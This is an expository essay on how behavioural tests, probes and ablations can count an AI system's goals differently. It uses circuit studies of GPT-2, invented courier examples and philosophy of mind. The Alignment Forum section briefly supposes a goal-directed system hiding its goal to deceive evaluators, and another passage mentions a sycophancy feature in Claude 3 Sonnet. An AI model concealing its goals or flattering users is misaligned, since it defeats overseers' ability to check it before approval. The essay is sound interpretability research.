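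| Type | Corrupt one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output fails | No change |
| OR | No change | Output recovers |
| ADDER | Output partly falls | Output partly recovers |

Most studies only corrupt inputs, so they find AND gates but tend to miss all or part of each OR gate. Also searching for the smallest circuit makes this worse, because the search can drop one of two interchangeable paths without losing accuracy. The path it keeps may depend on the search order, so two runs can report different circuits in the same network.

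Chen and colleagues ran both experiments on GPT-2's naming task and found that the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different functions. This suggests a way to count sub-capacities: parts joined by AND are candidates for separate sub-capacities, since each does something the others can't, while parts joined by OR are more likely to be alternative ways of providing the same one.

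Real components rarely match one gate type exactly. The invented courier loses five turns without X and one without Y, which is only close to an OR gate. The classification also depends on how many connections each experiment keeps. If one keeps many more than the other, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR. Chen and colleagues found that the circuits from their combined method reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary ones. Knowing the gate types would matter more to someone trying to remove a capacity, who has to disable every path into an OR gate.

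### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that performs a task perfectly may be only one of many that can. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again, penalizing reuse of connections from the first circuit. Both circuits always preferred the right name. They had 1,158 and 1,289 of the network's roughly 32,500 connections, and shared only 96.

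Each circuit works without anyone ablating the other first, unlike a backup that becomes active after damage. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections, and the search could still find a good circuit with any one of the three excluded. They conclude that a circuit found in this way is one valid mechanism among many and shouldn't count as *the* mechanism for the task.

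However, their own results suggest that the two circuits may not be independent backups. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the remaining network still contained about 93% of the second circuit. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are important, or the other connections interfere when the first circuit is missing. The drop is also less surprising because the search favoured circuits whose removal would damage performance.

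The search may also partly create what it finds. There are an enormous number of ways to choose about 1,200 connections from 32,500, and switching off the rest puts the network in a state it never normally enters. The results show that each set of connections can do the task, but the intact network may not use them that way. A useful control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights.

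In very small networks, researchers can check every possibility. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) and found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error. Finding the right parts also doesn't always settle what they compute, because the same circuit can have more than one interpretation. One of their networks computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR, four fitted the network's neurons.

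In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) applied this kind of exhaustive test to three small language models. The models answered questions that took two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity from the first step alone. This often made the model give the intermediate answer ("France") instead of the final one ("Paris"), while replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

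Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to make the model prefer the wrong answer. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do this. Among the questions where the whole group had this effect, there were two such subsets for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

These subsets needn't be backups for each other. The neurons' effects on the margin were close to additive, so two different subsets could each push the margin past zero. This fits the finding that separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 questions where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so the exact contrast is provisional. But the general point follows from arithmetic, because many different sets of small changes can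 add up to reverse a nearly balanced choice.

The number of circuits also depends on how much error a researcher accepts. *ApproxBrain* (2026) examined a network that follows the wiring of a real nervous system. Under a strict error limit, the researchers found one smallest set of neurons that could do the task. When they doubled the limit, they found at least three sets, each with 148 or 149 neurons. Researchers who report the number of circuits should therefore also report the error limit they used.

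### A procedure for finding the parts

A researcher who wants to know whether the courier's capacity to choose roads depends on X, Y or both could proceed as follows:

1. *Fix the measure.* Record both the margin and the number of right turns, and decide in advance how large a loss matters.
2. *Vary the dose.* Choose pairs of junctions that call for different turns. Set X to several values between its normal value and its value at the partner junction, and measure Y's contribution each time. Check whether Y still favours the right road when X is neutral. A steady change in Y suggests a standing coupling, while a sudden jump would suggest that Y switches on when X fails.
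3. *Ablate in combination.* Remove X, Y and then both. Next, remove X while holding Y at its normal output, to measure how much Y's response protects the courier.
4. *Use several types of ablation.* Set X to zero, to its average, and to its value from other junctions. Compare each result with the same change to random components.
5. *Test other inputs.* Repeat the experiment at new junctions and in new towns, including places where X is normally inactive.

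With many components, the third step soon becomes impractical. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and each extra neuron doubles the number. Gong and colleagues' method needs fewer tests and is a way to start, because it tests each candidate only with the main parts present and with them removed. But the researcher must already know the main parts, and the method could miss two backups that compensate for each other as well as for X.

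Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the fourth step matters. A small model answered questions about capital cities, such as choosing between Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because they had nearly the same values on every question. The margin depended on those values, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Without the replacement test, the 27% drop would have looked like good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

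In the two-step questions, swapping the neurons' activity between questions reduced the margin, so those neurons seem to respond to the content of the question. Their influence carried over to rewordings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions. A group of neurons that steers the model from Paris to France may therefore help it answer that question without being part of a general capacity to combine two facts.

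## When the criteria disagree

Behavioural tests, probes and ablations can all give correct results and still support different counts of the same system's goals. The table compares the three criteria behind those counts.

| | Behavioural | Functional | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | The outcome that best predicts choices across a set of situations | A state or process that steers choices towards an outcome, whatever it is made of | A part, or set of parts, that changes the outcome pursued when someone alters it |
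| One capacity | A kind of task at which the system reliably succeeds | One contribution to a larger performance | A set of parts whose removal damages the performance |
| Noise | Belongs to the policy and lowers a goal's score | A slip between the goal state and the action, or a change in the state itself | Comes from particular parts, such as the sampler |
| Rerouting | Supports the goal, whatever produces the detour | Supports the goal if the same state selects both routes | May reveal a separate mechanism for each route |
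| Typical error | Merging goals that the tests never separated | Assuming a neat role that nothing inside performs | Counting a backup as a second goal, or taking readable information for a goal |

### Three conflicts

The couriers below and their results are invented. Two of them work in a town with 12 junctions. One plans forwards, trying out roads from where it stands until a chain of them reaches the depot. The other plans backwards, like the simulated rats, by following a signal that spreads from the depot and weakens at each junction. On every map of the town, they make the same moves with the same probabilities. For example, both take a detour 85 times in 100 when route A is shut.

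The two couriers have the same goal by a behavioural criterion. They also have the same goal by a functional criterion, because a stored destination determines the route in each. They differ by a mechanistic criterion, because the parts that produce the route have little in common. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs deliveries in this town. But in a town with 200 junctions, the signal might fade before it reached the backward planner, much as the Sokoban network's plans faded on large boards.

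Another courier has a brightness detector and heads for the brightest thing it sees. This is a white parcel by day and a lamp at night, and the courier reaches each in 95 of 100 runs. An observer who scores days and nights separately will count two goals, but one who ablates the detector will find a single mechanism, because both rates fall to about 50. The two counts agree if the observer describes the outcome as reaching "the brightest object", but the observer has to think of that description first. Painting the parcel black would test the description. If it is right, the courier should ignore the parcel even by day.

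The ablation alone wouldn't have shown that there was one goal. Suppose a courier has a clock that sets its destination to the parcel by day and the lamp at night, and uses the same steering for both. Removing the steering would also lower both rates to about 50. But this courier should still go to a black parcel by day if it can recognise one.

In the last courier, a probe reads "depot" from the network's activity with 98% accuracy. When a researcher overwrites that state with "yard", the courier still reaches the depot in 90 of 100 runs, as often as before, because it has memorised the turns. The edited state controls only the printer, so the receipts now record deliveries to the yard. The probe correctly identified the destination, but the state it found didn't send the courier there. Before concluding this, the researcher would need to rule out a second copy of the destination that had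 compensated for the edit.

### Goals as patterns

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has a goal if attributing that goal explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. The philosopher Donald Davidson developed a version of this view in the 1970s. As Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson's interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from their behaviour alone. On this view the forward and backward planners have the same goal, and the courier with the misleading receipts has the depot as its goal too.

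Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a test for whether such a pattern is real. His example is an image of 900 dots that form black and white stripes, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If describing the image as "stripes, with these exceptions" takes fewer, the stripes are a real pattern, even if nobody has noticed them. In the same way, a belief or desire is real if attributing it captures a pattern in what someone does.

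The courier that chose the parcel at 70 of 100 forks narrowly passes this test. Listing its choices one by one takes 100 bits. A code based on a 70% parcel rate takes about 88, plus a few bits to state the rate.

Dennett doesn't require the pattern to match anything inside the system. He had a program make similar stripes in two ways. It either printed perfect stripes and added errors, or scattered dots around five centres and repeatedly sharpened the result. He argues that it can be rational to describe both images as stripes even if we can tell which process made each. He contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, with noise added on top.

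*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* summarises Dennett's approach as roughly the claim that no observer-independent truth exists about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. This overstates Dennett's position in *Real Patterns*, where the observer chooses between rival patterns, but whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on the observer.

Davidson thought the choice between two equally good interpretations of a person was harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks such interpretations can really conflict. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict Ella's behaviour well over the years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can count his failed prediction among the errors he always expected to make, as Brown does with his own mistakes.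 Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

This indeterminacy is less stable than it looks, at least in simple cases. Suppose one observer of the invented courier says that it wants the parcel, and another says that it wants whichever object is nearer. Over 100 forks, they make the same prediction 60 times and are right in 50 of those cases. At the other 40 forks, each is right 20 times, so each makes 70 correct predictions in total. Because they are right 83% of the time when they agree, a third observer who uses both descriptions can improve on either by being more confident in those cases. Recording the choices then takes about 79 bits instead of 88, and this saving is larger than the number of bits needed to add the second description.

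The same is true whenever two equally successful rival descriptions predict a choice between two options and sometimes disagree. Pooling them improves the fit, though not always by enough to justify the added complexity. Dennett could reply that the combined description takes more work to use, which he does count against a description. But then the first two observers are choosing between convenient approximations, and a third description fits the courier's behaviour better than either.

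### The lookup table

Interpretationism has trouble with systems whose good behaviour comes from the wrong kind of process. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. It could talk like an intelligent person for an hour only by looking up lines, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence.

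A courier could work in the same way. Suppose its town has 20 roads, each open or shut, which makes 2²⁰ or about a million possible maps. With 12 junctions and a fixed depot, a table of about 12.6 million entries could store the move probabilities for every situation. If someone copied those probabilities from the forward planner, the two couriers would behave alike on every possible map of the town. An interpretationist would have to attribute the same goal to both. Block's reasoning suggests that only the planner has it, because nothing in the other courier searches for a route to the depot.

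The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the talking machine lacks intelligence, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* he argues that its linguistic behaviour explains this, not its inner processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that a friend whispers to him. The man is only repeating what he was told, just as the courier with the table repeats choices that the planner made. This reply depends on counting the origin of the answers as part of the behaviour, and a log of the courier's moves doesn't record where those moves came from.

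Interpretationists can also point to the table's size. Each new road doubles the table, so 60 roads would require more than 10¹⁹ entries, while the planner's map would grow by only 40 roads. A trained network that handles arbitrary closures in a large town can't be storing every entry, so it must be computing something. The table is therefore a poor model of real systems, but this doesn't answer Block, whose argument requires only that such a table be possible.

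Even a description of behaviour can assume a goal. In another essay, Block observes that the motions of throwing might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get ants off. An observer who logs "The courier delivered the parcel" instead of the neutral "The courier stopped at the depot with the parcel" has already credited the courier with an aim, and so has partly answered the question of which goals it has.

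### Goals as internal states

*Representational realists* say that a system has a goal only if some state inside it represents the outcome and has the right effects on what the system does. The philosopher David Lewis took a step towards this view in 1974, when he let the interpreter use every physical fact about a person and not just behaviour. Chalmers adapts the idea to AI, where the interpreter has to work out a neural network's goals and beliefs from its algorithm, its internal states and the relevant facts about its environment.

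Chalmers divides theories of representation into those based on the *information* a state carries (what it correlates with) and those based on its *use* (what it goes on to cause). The state that controlled the courier's receipts carried information about the destination, but the courier used it for reporting, not steering.

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the gap in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) with Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. Because a probe might have computed the board from the moves, researchers also edited the network's representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to fit the edited version.

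That experiment concerned something like a belief. Chalmers points out that goals are harder to identify, because a probe needs training examples with known answers, and researchers rarely know a network's goals independently. A state may also represent an outcome without showing the system's attitude to it. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, has a feature that its developers labelled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that this feature could reflect a trait rather than an explicit goal of being sycophantic.

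Realists may also have to look beyond the network, because on the most popular theories of mental content, what a state represents depends partly on its surroundings. Suppose two identical couriers work in towns that look the same. The state that represents the northern depot in one courier would represent the southern depot in the other, so their goals would differ even though their parts match.

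Goldstein and Levinstein think that realists are in a better position than interpretationists to tell whether language models have beliefs and desires. Researchers can inspect everything inside a model, while its behaviour may shift with small changes to the prompt. They suggest two ways for an interpretationist to deal with that instability. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so an agent playing chess would want to win and have no interest in the previous day's poetry. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the model's behaviour in every conversation. The same transcripts can therefore yield many goals or one, depending on which approach the interpretationist takes.

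The difficulty remains even with access to the system's internals. If a representation guides behaviour under one prompt but not another, a realist also has to ask whether it counts as a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

### One role, many realisations

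*Functionalists* identify a goal by its role, so they can say that the forward and backward planners have the same goal. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. It relies on a distinction that Block and Fodor drew in 1972 between types and tokens. Each courier's goal may be identical to a particular state of its hardware (a token), even if the couriers with that goal share no single kind of hardware state (a type).

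The functionalist still has to say which role makes something a goal. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a simple version of the theory that identifies a mental state with the total state of a machine, defined by what the machine does in response to every input and which state it enters next. This is too strict for counting goals. Two couriers on their way to the depot would be in different total states if one of them was also counting lamp posts, so they would not count as sharing a goal.

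A looser definition might require only that the state steer the courier. But in another invented variant, one state chooses the roads and a second determines when the courier has arrived. A researcher sets the first to "yard" and leaves the second at "depot". The courier drives to the yard, doesn't register that it has arrived, and keeps circling. Its goal is the yard if the role of a goal is to steer, but the depot if that role is to end the search.

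Requiring both roles seems better. The edited courier would then have no single goal, which fairly describes a machine that circles a yard without stopping. The drawback is that some simpler systems, which can steer but cannot tell when they have arrived, would have no goals either.

### Behavioural or structural?

Researchers on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, have argued about whether goal-directedness is a property of behaviour or of internal structure. One began by claiming that it had to be behavioural, because people ask about an AI system's goals to predict whether it will be safe and useful, and both depend only on what it does. On this view, two systems that always act alike should count as equally goal-directed.

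One critic compared goals to anger, which helps us predict whether someone will throw a punch but is an internal state that a person can hide, fake or be too tired to act on. Another argued that even if safety depends only on behaviour, goals could be among the causes of that behaviour, and a cause need not be defined by its effects. This second objection succeeds, and the defender of the behavioural view conceded that the original argument had failed.

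A revised version, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, keeps the claim that what matters is the range of things a goal-directed system would do. It accepts that looking inside the system is probably the only practical way to check, and that researchers should try other approaches if nobody can describe that range. A commenter asked about deception, since a system with a goal could behave in almost any way for a while to hide it. The reply was that the system must eventually act on the goal to achieve it. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to approve the system before then.

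*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* argues for a second, structural sense of the term, in which a system is goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that searches for ways to achieve it. The post compares this with the difference between two kinds of simple computing machine: nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states, and deterministic automata, which have only one. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, which usually needs exponentially more states. The two give the same output for every input and differ only in their internal structure.

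The post also conjectures that, under assumptions such as complicated goals and varied environments, a system with goal-directed behaviour will have a goal-directed structure. It leaves open whether a collection of habits could achieve such goals reliably. One commenter objected to the post's example of two maze-solvers, one using habits and the other a search, arguing that they might behave alike in the mazes tested but wouldn't in all mazes.

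The commenter is probably right about most real systems, and much of the dispute is therefore about evidence. Both sides expect internal structure to help predict what a system will do in untested situations. They still disagree about systems that behave identically in every situation. The behavioural side overlooks one reason to ask about the goals of such systems: two couriers that respond alike to every map can respond differently when an engineer edits their networks.

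A 2026 workshop paper, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, tries to connect the two approaches through interventions. It proposes tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable. To test storage in the couriers, one could overwrite the suspected goal and check whether the destination changes on every route. The state behind the receipts would fail this test. To test stability, one could disturb a state slightly and see whether it recovers.

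An interpretationist could accept such results as evidence of how well a pattern will hold in new settings, and a realist could accept them as evidence of the goal itself. They would still disagree about the courier with the complete table, which reaches the depot whichever roads are shut but has no stored goal to overwrite. By these tests, it would only appear to have a goal. Arghal and colleagues treat goal-directedness as arising from beliefs, planning and action selection together, rather than locating the goal in one place, so they combined behavioural tests with probes.

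### Choosing by purpose

*Pluralists* let the purpose of the question determine the criterion. Chalmers, who describes himself as a pluralist about explanation, allows that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict better than an account of its goals. But the account of its goals may be easier to understand, give the system's reasons, and cover many cases that the algorithmic account treats separately. He also thinks there are several notions close to "belief", so disputes about which one is really belief are partly verbal.

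Once an observer has chosen a criterion, an attribution can be wrong. This holds even if goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue, or if agency depends on a frame, as Abel and colleagues argue. For example, if someone says that the brightness-seeking courier wants parcels, its failure to pursue a black parcel would show that they are wrong.

Dennett ties the choice of pattern to practical interests, but he also insists that some interpretations are simply wrong. Defending a bad one requires increasingly strange excuses, such as that a woman thought the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil. He contrasts everyday psychology with astrology, where people have gotten rich not by betting on the patterns "but only by selling the patterns to others."

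Pluralists give up the claim that one of two correct counts is the real one. This is acceptable as long as the observer states the purpose of the count before seeing the results. Otherwise, when a probe and a model's behaviour disagree about whether the model has a worrying goal, a developer could cite whichever one clears the model.

A behavioural criterion is usually enough for *prediction in familiar settings*. With A shut, the forward planner, the backward planner and the courier with the table each reach the depot in 85 of 100 runs. An observer who knows this can plan deliveries in the town without examining the internals of any of the three systems.

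Knowing the role that a state plays helps with *prediction in new settings*. An observer who knows that a courier steers by brightness can predict what it will do with a black parcel, while one who has only the daytime record will probably get it wrong. The mechanism can also matter, because the two planners have the same roles but only one depends on a signal that fades. Similarly, the reanalysis of the taxi network traced its failures to a weak position signal, which indicated the kinds of rides most likely to go wrong. More behavioural tests could reveal the same limits, but only if the observer included the right situations.

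To *change the system*, an engineer needs a mechanistic criterion and has to test it by intervening. Otherwise, in the example of the courier with the printer, the engineer might trust the probe and edit the state it reads as "depot". The parcels would still go to the depot, but every receipt would be false.
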